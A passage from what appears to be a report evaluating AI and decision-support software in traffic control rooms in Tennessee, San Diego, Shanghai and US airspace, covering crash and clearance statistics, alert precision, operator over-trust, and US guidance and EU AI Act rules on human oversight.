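Crashes and clearance times had already fallen by about a fifth before the software gave any advice. The new signs probably account for some of the drop, but the first stage covers only one summer. The department had also added emergency pull-offs, longer ramp lanes, cameras and better traffic signals over several years. Gantry construction continued into 2023, so the earlier years include roadworks, and crashes may have fallen partly because the work ended.

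### Did variable speed limits prevent crashes?

The most prominent result is a 14 per cent fall in crashes when the speed limits were lower than the road's normal maximum. Castro and Barbour compared the year before 20 June 2023 with the year after. For the first year, they ran old radar readings through the speed-limit software to find out when it would have lowered the limits.

| Speed limits at the time of the crash | Crashes a month, year before | Year after | Change |
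|---|---|---|---|
| Active, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The total number of crashes hardly changed, but traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, so crashes per vehicle fell by between 5 and 6 per cent. The title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the evaluation, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), credits the system with a 14 per cent reduction in crashes on the corridor. That overstates the result, which covers only crashes that happened while the variable speed limits were active.

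Chance may also explain part of the 14 per cent fall, from about 221 crashes in the first year to 190 in the second. If crashes occur independently, a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about one in eight such comparisons. The figures are also crashes per month, not per hour that the speed limits were active. If the limits were active for 14 per cent fewer hours in the second year, the risk per active hour did not change.

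Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, fell by half, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. A drop from about 86 to 43 a year is unlikely to be due to chance, and slowing drivers before they reach a queue is a plausible way to prevent such crashes. However, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) reports that a separate study of the same corridor found a fall of only 13.8 per cent after the signs went live. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, though the two studies may have counted secondary crashes differently.

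The speed limits correctly warned drivers of slow traffic 88 per cent of the time, with a false warning rate of 1.6 per cent. Vanderbilt University, which led development of the AI, measured this on a 4.2-mile stretch with 276 high-resolution cameras. Castro and Barbour don't give the formula for either rate. If 1.6 per cent is the share of warnings that were false, 98.4 per cent of warnings were right. If it is the share of cases without slow traffic that still triggered a warning, and traffic is slow 5 per cent of the time, about 74 per cent of warnings were right. These rates describe signs that the software controls and don't measure whether technicians notice its mistakes.

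### Faster clearance and better detection

Average clearance time fell by 20 per cent, from 333 to 267 minutes. Three technicians interviewed for the evaluation described typical clearance times of about 40 to 90 minutes, so a few very long incidents may account for much of the average. One of them said staff identified incidents sooner but took about as long as before to clear them once the response began. A major update of the department's traffic software in September 2022 made some earlier records hard to use. If staff began closing incident records earlier, the recorded times could have fallen even if roads were cleared no sooner.

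Castro and Barbour report two measures of improved incident detection. The share of crashes that the control room logged rose by 7 per cent, while the number of incidents it logged per year rose by 16 per cent, from 8,200 to 9,494. The federal summary gives only the 16 per cent figure.

The 7 per cent figure is the better measure of detection, because an agency can log more incidents either by detecting a larger share of them or because more occur. The 16 per cent rise also conflicts with the counts for the three stages, which total 12,179 incidents, or about 8,000 a year. That is almost 4 per cent fewer than the 12,652 for the same dates in earlier years. Castro and Barbour suggest that the fall during the two advice stages could mean fewer incidents occurred, but they don't reconcile the two totals.

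Over about five months, the control room recorded only 56 per cent of the crashes that the cameras detected between 5.30 am and 10 pm, so an operator who takes an empty incident list to mean a clear road would often be wrong. Missing records also affect the crash results, because a change in the share of crashes recorded can look like a change in safety.

### Five dollars back, or one

Castro and Barbour estimate that the project, including the new road equipment, returns $4.98 for every dollar spent. Nearly all the benefit comes from preventing crashes. Their method for crashes is stronger than the simple comparisons because they also looked at two nearby interstates. Crashes per year fell by 2 per cent on Interstate 24 but rose by 13 per cent on the other two combined. If Interstate 24 would otherwise have followed the same trend, the project prevented about 270 crashes a year.

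That estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison road. Crashes rose by about 20 per cent on one interstate and 9 per cent on the other, so using only one of them would give an estimate of either about 180 or about 385 prevented crashes. The estimated savings also depend on rare events, since one prevented fatal crash accounts for $13.2 million of the $29.8 million in annual crash savings. Without it, the return falls to about $2.80 per dollar spent.

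The separate study put the return at $1.13 per dollar. It counted benefits over ten years and discounted future benefits at 7 per cent a year, whereas Castro and Barbour used 15 years and 3.1 per cent. Applying the separate study's period and discount rate to Castro and Barbour's figures would reduce their return to about $3.10. Much of the remaining gap comes from crash savings, which the separate study estimated at only $10.1 million a year.

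The estimated benefit from reduced delay depends on the baseline. Drivers and passengers lost about 870,000 hours to delay in 2021, when traffic may still have been unusually light because of the pandemic, and 1.84 million in 2022. In the year after the signs began operating, they lost 1.43 million hours, which was 64 per cent more than in 2021, 22 per cent less than in 2022, and about 4 per cent less than the two-and-a-half-year average that Castro and Barbour used.

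Their report warns that people who depend on a good result may bias an evaluation. That risk applies here because the engineering firm Stantec both managed the project for the department and evaluated it, and Vanderbilt assessed speed limits controlled by software it had helped to develop. Readers can use the detailed tables to check their conclusions, but an evaluator with no part in the project would have been more convincing.

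### One operator's view of the advice

Stantec invited five control room staff to interviews, and four took part. Only one, who worked the morning shift, answered the questions about the software's advice. This operator rated the suggestions five out of five, found the work faster and easier, and routinely received the plan they expected. The questions were about September 2023 to March 2024, when the software still followed fixed rules, so the interviews do not cover the later AI version.

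Castro and Barbour infer from that one operator's answer that technicians changed or ignored few suggestions, but they present no log of decisions to confirm it. An operator may expect the software's plan because it is correct, because she has got used to the plans it usually recommends, or because she and the software rely on the same faulty detector.

The department had also defined success in a way that could hide over-trust. It wanted technicians to modify only a low percentage of suggestions and to ignore only a low percentage. Castro and Barbour write that the system must "get the operator to do it". A technician who approved every plan without looking would meet both targets.

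Some technicians used the speed limits as an alert. The morning operator looked for lower limits at unusual times and places, and often spotted crashes before the police received a call. An afternoon operator set the screen to show only the signs with lowered limits. This makes a slowdown easy to see, but a failed detector might then look the same as a clear road, which could lead to omission errors. The same operator reported fewer incidents over the summer, but wasn't sure whether the new signs or the school holidays were responsible.

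Castro and Barbour also warn that the software's advice can reverse when traffic swings between routes. On an earlier project on Long Island, New York, the swings were so severe that engineers had to correct the system before the evaluation could continue. An operator who receives contradictory advice two minutes apart may reasonably stop following it. The report recommends that developers dampen such swings, but it doesn't measure how often Tennessee's advice reversed.

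### San Diego's predictions and automatic approvals

San Diego's system for Interstate 15 did compare response plans, using the simulations described earlier. Dion and Skabardonis (2015) report in *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* that the system checked for unusual traffic every 15 minutes and, once operators confirmed an event, recommended the plan that most reduced travellers' total delay over the next 60 minutes.

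Each agency whose equipment the plan would change then had to approve it. Agencies could approve in advance, or set what happened if nobody replied in time. At first, no reply counted as rejection, so that operators would review each recommendation. In March 2014, when regular operation began, the team changed the setting so that the system carried out a plan unless somebody vetoed it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* describes a system that implements plans independently as the ultimate goal.

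Operators had few plans to veto because the software rejected most of them first. A plan initially had to cut delay by at least 25 per cent compared with doing nothing, but most plans scored between a 5 per cent increase in delay and a 5 per cent reduction. The team lowered the threshold to 18 and then 8 per cent in May 2014, to 7 per cent in March 2015 and to 6 per cent in May 2015, but the system still implemented very few plans. Some team members opposed going lower because frequent changes could disrupt traffic.

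For example, one incident was expected to block four northbound lanes for three hours. The best of five plans would have reduced total delay by 0.29 per cent, and two would have increased it by 5.20 and 3.87 per cent. During another incident, in March 2015, the software produced plans ten times in two hours. The two plans with scores would have saved 3.9 and 1.4 per cent, both below the 7 per cent threshold, so the software implemented none.

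Whether a plan meets a percentage threshold also depends on how large an area the score covers. If a plan saves 50 person-hours in an area with 500 person-hours of delay, the saving is 10 per cent and the plan passes. If the software includes more roads and counts 1,000 person-hours of delay, the same plan saves 5 per cent and fails. The San Diego team changed the area's size twice in the first four months, so scores from different months are not directly comparable.

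Some scores were also wrong because the software replaced accurate readings. Traffic is light just downstream of a blockage, and the data service often labelled those low readings as faulty. The software then substituted typical past readings, which made the scores swing suddenly. An operator who checked the camera would have seen the blockage, but not that the simulation was using past readings for the road beyond it. The team reported a correction in November 2014, eight months after regular operation began.

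### What the San Diego evaluation measured

Evaluators planned to measure much of what is missing in Tennessee. *Integrated Corridor Management Initiative* (Lee and Pack, 2012) describes plans to test the software's accuracy and speed and to survey operators. Project staff also built a tool to compare predicted and actual traffic. But Dion and Skabardonis reported that no results on the decision support system's performance were public as of June 2015.

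They do give one measure of error, but it is for a different simulation, which analysts built in 2008 to estimate the project's benefits. That simulation underestimated travel demand by 20 per cent, and the analysts corrected it before using it again. The control room's own simulation may have been much better, but without a measure of its error, readers can't tell whether a predicted saving of 6 per cent was a real difference between plans.

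The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021) summarises the later assessment, reporting that the control room did not use the system daily and activated it only a few times during the evaluation. In modelling after deployment, the benefits easily outweighed the costs, and travel times became shorter and more reliable. The regional agency also found the system helpful after major crashes and during sporting events and bad weather.

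The modelled benefits are weaker evidence than measured ones. Analysts planned to estimate them with the same simulation that the control room used to choose plans, after adding survey data on drivers. If that simulation overestimates how many drivers will follow a diversion, it will recommend too many diversions, and the same error will make them appear to work. The surveys suggest that this assumption matters, since 56 per cent of morning drivers said before the system started that they would not take another route if an incident or construction congested the freeway.

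A simple before-and-after comparison would have had trouble detecting any benefit from so few activations. Suppose congestion on a corridor causes 1 million person-hours of delay a year, and operators activate ten plans that each save 200 person-hours. Together the plans save 2,000 person-hours, or 0.2 per cent of the delay, while traffic growth alone could change the delay by several per cent. An evaluator would have to compare incidents in which operators activated a plan with similar incidents in which they did not.

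The San Diego system was also used so little that operators had little chance to learn when its advice was reliable. Dion and Skabardonis recommend running such trials on a freeway where traffic is well understood. San Diego had recently opened express lanes on the same corridor and let all drivers use them free during major incidents, which probably reduced the need to divert traffic onto city streets.

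### Shanghai's congestion agent

Shanghai's traffic police use an AI congestion agent that covers more than 1,200 junctions, 15 priority roads and five central areas, according to Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026). Earlier versions only adjusted signals, but the agent can also propose changes to lanes and to how signals in an area work together.

| Where the agent works | Reported rise in average speed | Time for a trip that took 20 minutes |
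|---|---|---|
| More than 1,200 junctions | 4.1% | 19.2 minutes |
| 15 priority roads | 14.3% | 17.5 minutes |
| Five central areas | 12% | 17.9 minutes |

Xinhua's article doesn't give the dates the police compared or any results for similar roads without the agent. If the police chose the 15 roads because they were badly congested, speeds there may have risen anyway. For example, if a city picks its ten slowest junctions in a given week, some will be slow because of a burst pipe or a broken-down bus, and will recover the next week whether or not anybody changes the signals.

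Near Changhai Hospital, the agent found that drivers were queuing on the road because the hospital car park was full. The police then coordinated the signals at 20 junctions in an area of 1.7 square kilometres. Average speed rose by 13.2 per cent even though traffic increased by 14.9 per cent, according to data from navigation services. This is better evidence than a rise in speed alone, because lighter traffic can't explain it. But the article doesn't compare the area with another, or report whether the police also did anything about the car park.

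The Xinhua article reports that police officers used to spend much of the morning rush adjusting signals by hand and now have more time for other work. This could help them respond to incidents but also leave them out of practice if the agent fails. Xinhua does not report how often officers reject the agent's proposals, so the speed figures provide no evidence of how much they rely on it.

### Rerouting advice in US airspace

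The Federal Aviation Administration's SMART system gives similar advice for aircraft. It uses 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find flights that planners could reroute before airspace becomes too busy. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) reports that specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to local facilities. Local managers decide whether to act.

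The agency began limited use around Washington in September 2026. On 10 November, it announced that the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, and that it would expand the system to all 22 en route centres. The time saved totals 30 hours over about seven weeks. These savings must be based on estimates of the time and fuel each flight would have used on its original route.

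More than two dozen lawmakers had called for a pause in the Washington rollout and asked how the agency had tested the system and trained staff. The November announcement contained no answers to those questions. The 180 flights are also little evidence of the managers' judgement without a count of the recommendations they rejected. Several levels of human review could catch more errors or diffuse responsibility.

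### Separating the software from everything else

An agency can learn more from a staged introduction if it plans the stages as a test. For example, it could divide a motorway into sections and choose at random which ones get the software first. The sections still waiting would then show the effect of weather and traffic growth. But a queue can spread from one section into the next, so separate corridors would make a cleaner comparison.

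Tennessee could have isolated the software's effect by switching it off for some weeks after the road equipment was installed, but the department preferred not to withhold a possible benefit from drivers. It could instead have kept the speed limits on and turned off only the software's advice to technicians, since nobody yet knew whether that advice helped.

While San Diego was introducing its system, operators spent two months in 2013 approving or rejecting commands that the system did not send to the road. Agencies can use a period like this to study more safely which plans operators accept, though not how a diversion affects traffic. They could also include deliberately bad plans without any risk that one would reach the signs.

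Traffic can improve after a new system is introduced even if operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an old system is right 80 per cent of the time and operators correct 60 per cent of its errors, so 92 per cent of final decisions are right. The new system is right 95 per cent of the time, but operators trust it more and correct only 20 per cent of its errors, so 96 per cent of final decisions are right. A before-and-after study would find an improvement, and the agency might not discover how rarely its operators catch errors until something made the software much less reliable.

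### Records that would reveal over-trust

To detect over-trust, an agency needs a record of each recommendation, the data behind it and what the operator did. The record should distinguish plans she approved from plans that went ahead because she did not reply. Otherwise, under San Diego's later setting, an operator away from her desk would appear to accept every plan. The record should also include how long she took and whether she opened a camera, since a correct decision made without looking may have been luck.

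A reviewer then has to judge whether each plan was good, preferably without knowing what the operator decided. The reviewer should use only the information available at the time, because a sensible diversion can fail if a second crash blocks the other road. The outcome is still worth recording, but it can't replace this judgement.

An agency doesn't have to review every plan. Suppose operators accept 930 of 1,000 plans and reject 70. Reviewers examine all 70 rejected plans and find 20 bad ones. They also examine a random sample of 100 accepted plans and find four bad ones, which suggests about 37 among all 930. By this estimate, operators caught about 20 of 57 bad plans (35 per cent) and rejected about 50 of 943 good ones (5 per cent).

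If the agency reviewed only the rejected plans, it would see 20 errors caught and none missed. The sample of 100 accepted plans shows that some errors were missed, but it is too small to give a precise estimate of how many. The 930 accepted plans could plausibly include anywhere from 10 to 92 bad ones, which puts the share of errors caught between about 18 and 66 per cent. Reviewing several hundred accepted plans would narrow that range.

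Published accounts of these four systems don't include records of how operators responded to each recommendation. Castro and Barbour infer from an interview how often Tennessee's operators accepted recommendations. Dion and Skabardonis's table counts the events San Diego's software identified and the evaluations it ran, but not operators' approvals or rejections. Xinhua's article on Shanghai and Pope's on SMART report improvements in speed or flight time, but not the decisions that led to them. Other agencies may have published better records, and any control room that already logs its software's recommendations could start by adding the operator's response to each one.

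## Alarm records, surveys and interviews in traffic control rooms

Some agencies have checked their detectors' alerts against video to measure precision on real roads. A few have asked operators how they respond to the alerts, and interviews help explain why staff use or ignore a tool. Most of this evidence concerns software that detects incidents after they happen, although an evaluation in St. Louis also covers predictions.

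### How many alerts are true

In a trial reported in 2016, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute ran commercial video software on 24 Houston cameras for 12 weeks. The software raised 974 alerts for stopped vehicles, of which 56 per cent were relevant, 24 per cent false and 20 per cent correct but of no interest to operators. It found 34 incidents an average of seven minutes before the region's existing system did, but detected only 14 per cent of the events that people observed.

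Guin, Hunter and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Technology Testbed on I-475*, checked 10,125 alarms recorded over 91 days in 2018 from 186 cameras along 16 miles of interstate in Georgia. The researchers confirmed 87.8 per cent from images and short video clips, and found no evidence of an incident for 12.1 per cent. They call the second group unverifiable instead of false, because a stopped car may have driven out of view. Precision was therefore between 88 and almost 100 per cent. They had no independent record of incidents that the software missed.

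The Georgia road had very little regular congestion, so the software rarely had to distinguish a queue from a breakdown. That distinction is harder to make on busier roads. In early 2025, researchers ran three commercial systems on six existing cameras in Broward County, Florida. Outside rush hours, 29 to 56 per cent of the stopped-vehicle alerts were false, depending on the system. During rush hours, 44 to 81 per cent were false, partly because the software mistook cars in stop-and-go traffic for breakdowns. In rain, 42 of one system's 45 alerts were false.

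Precision is also low for some rare events. According to SAME's *Driving the Future* (2025), a set of slides from a US engineers' society, only 12 of 58 pedestrian alerts from cameras on a Fort Worth interstate were true. Operators therefore had to reject about four false alerts for each true one. That seems a small burden, since police removed people from the highway in three cases.

Predictions were the least accurate. The Missouri Department of Transportation bought software that marked stretches of interstate around St. Louis where a crash was likely. The department's *I-270 Predictive Layered Operations Initiatives* (2024) reports that in eight monthly checks in 2022 and 2023, between 1.4 and 10.9 per cent of the areas shown to operators matched a crash in the correct direction of travel.

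The software performed best in the last month, after the supplier had reduced the number of areas and shortened the period each prediction covered from three hours to one. A shorter period makes a chance match less likely, so the software had probably improved, but one month is weak evidence. The monthly checks also didn't compare the software with a simple list of the places and hours where crashes usually happen.

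| Place | Subject of the alerts | Alerts checked | Share confirmed as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Stopped vehicles | 974 | 76% |
| Interstate 475, Georgia | Mostly stopped vehicles | 10,125 | 88% |
| Broward County, Florida | Stopped vehicles | 588 | 19–71%, by system and time of day |
| Fort Worth | Pedestrians | 58 | 21% |
| St. Louis | Likely crashes | Eight months of predictions | 1–11%, by month |

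### When a true alert is no use

In Georgia, 77 per cent of alarms were for vehicles stopped on the shoulder. A driver who pulls over to make a phone call can trigger one after 30 seconds. The alarm is true, but the operator usually only has to dismiss it. Guin and colleagues concluded that the unverifiable alarms were probably not a reason to reject the system. They worried more about the time operators would spend confirming true alarms for very minor incidents. The system also had no category for crashes, so a crash would appear as a stopped vehicle or congestion among more than 100 other alarms that day.

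The Houston and Georgia systems each raised about half an alert per camera per day. In St. Louis, about five people watch about 650 cameras while doing other work. At the same rates, software on every camera there would raise 310 to 390 alerts a day, or 13 to 16 an hour. If each check took two minutes, checking them would take about half of one person's time, and more in the daytime, when alarms are most frequent.

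Alerts can also report events that operators already know about, and measures of precision still count these alerts as correct. Operators in St. Louis complained most about duplicates, which made them check an incident they had just verified. One said that the incident software often reported events staff already knew about, and that the video software flagged maintenance vehicles as stopped vehicles.

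Reports from drivers' phones add to the duplication. From February to April 2018, drivers using the navigation app Waze reported 54,237 accidents in the Atlanta area, while the state's log listed 5,005. Guin and colleagues could match fewer than half of the state's records to a Waze report. Across all the matches they found, the Waze report came first in 57 per cent of cases, usually by 5 to 15 minutes. The app can give useful early warnings, but operators have to find them among many more reports.

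The Georgia researchers developed a filter to reduce the number of alarms. A car on the shoulder may trigger only one alarm, while a serious crash can trigger several as traffic backs up past more cameras. The filter groups alarms that are close together in time and place, then uses how each group develops to separate likely serious incidents from minor ones. It also gives each group a confidence value, so a busy operator can look at the high-confidence groups first. The filter showed promise in reducing recorded alarms to a small number of such groups.

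A filter like this may need more alarms to reach high confidence, but a car that stalls in a lane on an empty road at three in the morning might trigger only one. The researchers consider automatic detection especially relevant on quiet roads, where few drivers are around to report an incident, but the filter could also most easily give a dangerous incident low priority there.

### What surveys of control rooms found

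By the early 2000s, many American control rooms had given up on automatic incident detection and returned to watching cameras and taking phone calls. Parkany and Xie (2005), in *A Complete Review of Incident Detection Algorithms & Their Deployment*, surveyed centres across the country and found that more than half of respondents were dissatisfied with their systems. They complained of frequent malfunctions, false alarms, difficult calibration and slow detection. Most algorithms of the time used readings from detectors in the road, and an algorithm tuned for one stretch often didn't work on another.

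In *Traffic Management Center Use of Incident Detection Algorithms*, Williams and Guin (2007) investigated why so few centres used automatic incident detection. They surveyed staff across the country who made or influenced decisions about operations and new systems, and compared automatic detection with existing methods on measured or perceived performance. Seventy per cent of respondents said their current detection methods were already insufficient, and another 20 per cent expected them to become so, which suggests that satisfaction with existing methods did not explain the low use. Guin and colleagues later summarised the survey response as lukewarm, mainly because of false alarms and because systems could not tell a crash from a minor stoppage.

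The survey's respondents were decision-makers, so their answers are better evidence of why centres did without such systems than of how operators treat alerts. Their views of performance can also be out of date, because a manager who switched off a bad detector years ago may have no experience of a better one.

Video analysis was still mostly at the trial stage in 2021. For *Automated Video Traffic Monitoring and Analysis* (2021), California's transport department (Caltrans) sent a survey to every state and the District of Columbia. Eleven states replied, and seven of them had used, tested or planned to use such software, though none statewide. Most of the projects involved 16 cameras or fewer. Arkansas named cost as the main obstacle to wider use, and Minnesota said cost might prevent a full rollout. Because 40 agencies didn't reply, the survey can't show how common the technology was nationally.

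Newer systems also use data from cars. Click2Houston's *Smart roads TxDOT to use AI to help detect Houston traffic incidents* (2025) describes software that infers incidents from vehicles' speed, location, braking and swerving. Its supplier says it has detected crashes in Austin about nine minutes sooner than emergency calls, on average. That figure does not show how many crashes the software misses, and missed crashes were the main weakness in the earlier Houston trial. In a demonstration, the software warned nearby drivers through their navigation devices at the same time as it alerted the control room, so an operator couldn't stop a false warning before it reached drivers.

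Agencies still have trouble measuring the benefits. Michigan DOT tested several suppliers' video software at a site in Detroit. The results suggested that the software could improve safety, but the pilot's limitations made this hard to verify.

Complaints seem to have shifted from malfunctions and false alarms to cost, duplicate alerts and alerts about minor events. The comparison is loose because the surveys and interviews used different questions and participants.

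### How operators confirm an alert

In January 2023, the St. Louis evaluators interviewed six control-room staff, three emergency responders who drive to incidents, and four managers. The control-room staff generally confirmed an alert by finding the location on a camera. The video software emailed alerts with a picture and a short clip, which some staff named as the software's biggest benefit. Other reports were harder to confirm, and one supervisor said staff couldn't easily verify a pothole.

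A clip can save an operator from moving the camera. The video software relied on each camera pointing in a preset direction, and the most common cause of false alerts was a camera that had moved. An operator who turns a camera to check one incident may therefore trigger a false alert and stop the software from monitoring the original view. Accuracy fell in the last two months checked, and Missouri DOT attributes much of the fall to camera movement. In the Florida test, cameras returned to their preset view after 15 minutes without use.

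Control rooms also look for agreement between sources. Parkany and Xie describe centres that accepted an incident as real after two or three phone calls about the same place. Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources share data. In St. Louis, the incident software and the control room's main traffic system began to report more incidents at the same time in 2023. The main system had started to receive Waze reports, so the two screens often showed the same alert. An operator who treated the match as confirmation would have counted one driver's report twice.

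One St. Louis operator preferred to keep the incident software separate from the main system, so that staff could verify incidents first. Most of her colleagues wanted the two connected, which would save typing but could let an unchecked report enter the official log.

### Why staff ignored the predictions

St. Louis staff did not act on any of the predicted crash areas during the project. Missouri DOT attributes this to low staffing and the predictions' low accuracy at the start. One supervisor had stopped using the predictions because they were inaccurate, and another said they added nothing beyond normal congestion. An emergency responder had not known the feature existed.

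One manager said the predictions would have to be 100 per cent accurate before staff could act on them, and that experienced staff already knew where to wait. Under the rule for deciding when to divert traffic, the required accuracy depends on the costs. If 10.9 per cent of predictions are right, sending a patrol is worthwhile when its average benefit at a correctly predicted crash is more than about eight times the cost of a wasted trip. If only 1.4 per cent are right, the benefit must be more than about 70 times that cost. Both conditions are harder to meet because patrols would not prevent every predicted crash.

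Ignoring the early predictions was therefore probably sensible, but staff who stop looking at a tool may not notice when it improves. The predictions' best month came nine months after the interviews, and the project ended soon afterwards, so managers had little time to gain confidence in the new version.

Overselling may also have damaged trust. One manager said they had to sell the platform to operators even when they knew it was not working, and that they lost operators' trust. Another had stopped using it because of its many problems. He still rated its incident management four out of five, but its predictions only one. An agency that buys several functions on one platform should ask about each separately, because a single score could hide such differences.

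Even correct outputs were less useful to staff who already knew the local traffic. Two managers wanted predictions only for unusual times and places, and one said congestion alerts could distract experienced staff. A shift supervisor thought the incident software was probably more valuable to new operators. New operators may learn the most from it, but they are also less likely to recognise its mistakes.

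Heavy workload discouraged the use of one tool but prompted the use of another. The project included a weather tool that could recommend how many trucks and how much salt each stretch of road needed. Maintenance staff had to enter a lot of data into it during snowstorms, when they were busiest, so they preferred existing tools that gave quick answers by zone. The shift supervisor, however, used the incident software only when the control room was short-staffed or when monitoring tunnels. When the room is short-staffed, fewer people are available to check the software's output, and Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention suggests that over-reliance is most likely then.

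### What the ratings measured

The six control-room staff gave the video software an average of 4.25 out of five, and the platform with the incident alerts and crash predictions 3.42. When asked which they would keep if they could have only one, three chose the video software and three chose the platform, despite its lower average score. Of those who chose the platform, two found it easy to use and accurate, and one lacked full access to the video software.

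The managers' average for the video software also appears to contain an error. Missouri DOT reports 3.25, but the three managers who rated the software gave it 3.5, 4.5 and 4, which average 4. The average falls to 3.25 if it includes the score of 1 that the fourth manager, who had never seen the video software, gave the crash predictions.

Even if the average were correct, it would not measure reliance. The interviewers asked about benefits, difficulties and improvements, but not about times when staff had followed a wrong alert or missed something because no alert appeared. Even if asked, operators could not have reported mistakes they never noticed. As with Tennessee's interviews, the answers are much better evidence of what annoyed people than of whether they trusted the software too much.

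### Why mistakes may leave no record

No published inquiry or incident report seems to describe a road operator following a wrong congestion forecast or diversion recommendation, but this does not show that such mistakes are rare. If a bad diversion delays 2,000 drivers by six minutes each, it wastes 200 vehicle-hours, but no driver loses enough time to prompt an investigation. The log shows an incident, an approved plan and congestion nearby, so a reviewer may blame the incident for all of the delay.

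A crash is more likely to be investigated, but investigators may focus on the drivers and vehicles. To show that software misled an operator, they would need to know what was on her screen at the time, which the control room may not have saved. Operators may be reluctant to report their mistakes if they expect blame, and an agency may fear being sued.

A missed event enters the record only if somebody finds out about it another way. For a long period, the St. Louis software predicted almost no crashes on Interstate 44, one of the region's busiest roads, because it looked for clusters of past crashes and those on Interstate 44 were more scattered. An operator could have taken the blank map to mean the road was safe, and no log would have shown that she checked the road less often.

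Logs can't always show whether operators ignored an alert. In the Florida test, only 12 to 27 per cent of the true stopped-vehicle alerts matched an incident in the state's database, depending on the system and time of day. Most of the others were for vehicles on the shoulder or in roadworks. The database can't show whether operators knew about these vehicles and considered them too minor to log, or never knew about them.

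The video software in St. Louis already recorded who cleared each alert, when and why, and stored a clip of the event. These records give a reviewer much of what they need to judge operators' decisions, but the agency would still need another source, such as police records, to find events that never triggered an alert.

In June 2025, *Human-AI Collaboration in TMC Operations* (Katsafanas, 2025) proposed a study of how American traffic management centres should combine AI with human judgement. Katsafanas submitted it for the freeway operations committee of the Transportation Research Board, a US research organisation. The study would have taken two to three years and cost between $250,000 and $499,000. It would have examined which decisions benefit most from AI, how to measure the results, and how to encourage operators and managers to trust and adopt it. The proposal is marked as critical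 and high priority, but it is listed as "Not Funded". Its questions focus on too little trust, and none directly covers how often operators follow wrong recommendations.

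## Official guidance and law on human oversight in traffic control

American traffic centres have had federal advice on working with automation since 1999, but they are not required to follow it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes legal duties on the suppliers and users of some traffic software and explicitly mentions automation bias.

### What US guidance asks of traffic centres

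The earliest advice is in the Federal Highway Administration's *Preliminary Human Factors Guidelines for Traffic Management Centers* (1999), which describes four possible roles for an operator, using traffic measurement as an example. As a direct performer, the operator judges traffic from camera pictures. Under manual control, she types sensor readings into a database. Under supervisory control, she reviews the readings and approves their transfer. Under executive control, the system transfers them without her involvement.

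The guidelines then give the example of a fictional city that chooses fully automatic measurement and asks operators to check only readings that look abnormal. Operators would then miss a stuck detector whose readings look normal. The same passage warns designers against tasks near the limit of what people can do, such as finding errors in large quantities of letters and figures.

Little research on traffic centres existed when the project began, so much of the advice in the guidelines came from other fields. They label each item as an accepted principle, a recommendation from recent research or an observation from site visits, so readers can judge how well supported it is.

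The Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Guidelines for Transportation Management Centers* (2018) contain the most direct advice on over-trust. They recommend that agencies:

- automate cautiously, starting with simple, low-risk tasks
- tell operators what the automation can't do, so that they don't become overconfident
- let the operator make the final decision on incidents and unusual events
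- let her bypass the automation or turn it off, and train her to do the work by hand
- log the automation's failures
- reserve alarms for conditions that need immediate action.

Most of the research behind this advice is general. The guidelines cite a well-known framework for choosing levels of automation, a review of research on vigilance, a psychology textbook and an experiment on how people respond to unreliable alarms. Much of the alarm advice comes from a guide to reviewing nuclear control rooms. These sources make the advice plausible, but they don't show how much it would reduce errors among traffic operators.

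Some of the guidance is also hard to apply. The guidelines say automated systems should be "reliable and error free", which would rule out every congestion forecast tested on recorded data. They advise giving more tasks to automation when workload is high, although Parasuraman and Manzey's account suggests that busy operators are the least likely to notice its mistakes. They also state that an operator with little time to consult other sources is equally likely to be right or wrong, which isn't true in general. An operator who accepted every alert from the citywide detector in the earlier example without checking would be wrong 92 per cent of the time.

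Later federal documents give less attention to over-trust. The Federal Highway Administration's 2021 report on decision support mentions it as a possible disadvantage, but mainly advises agencies on choosing, building and maintaining the tools. The Administration's March 2024 slides on predictive analytics include a readiness checklist covering policy, computer systems, data, purchasing and maintenance. Its questions include whether an agency has reliable records of what actually happened on the road and whether it will detect when a model needs retraining. Both would help an agency measure errors, but the checklist has no question about whether operators can recognise or override a bad prediction.

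The slides also state that predictive ramp metering and variable speed limits will need human factors testing, and that how people interact with predictions will determine whether agencies adopt them. The second claim is about adoption, not whether operators catch errors in the predictions.

### Does decision support reduce human bias?

According to the 2021 report, research has found that decision tools can reduce confirmation bias. Its source is *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management* (Robinson, Motamed and colleagues, 2017), which is a guidance document, not an experiment. Robinson and colleagues took the claim from the federal human factors guidelines, which were then under review and had the same lead author. The published guidelines list the benefit without citing a study, so the claim rests on the judgement of people who write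 guidance.

Both documents cite classic psychology experiments on the biases themselves, which show, for example, that people give too much weight to the first number they hear. These experiments don't test whether software helps.

If the first caller reports a crash on the northbound carriageway, an operator may search only the northbound cameras. Software that lists both directions could prompt her to check the southbound ones too, but she can also come to believe the software's answer and then try to confirm it. Robinson and colleagues describe such systems as offering an objective analysis, yet the Italian motorway program described earlier favoured whatever operators had often done before.

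An agency could test the claim in a drill by giving operators a wrong first report and counting how many correct it with and without the tool. It should repeat the drill with a correct report and wrong output from the tool, because a tool that reduces one bias could introduce another.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

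- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

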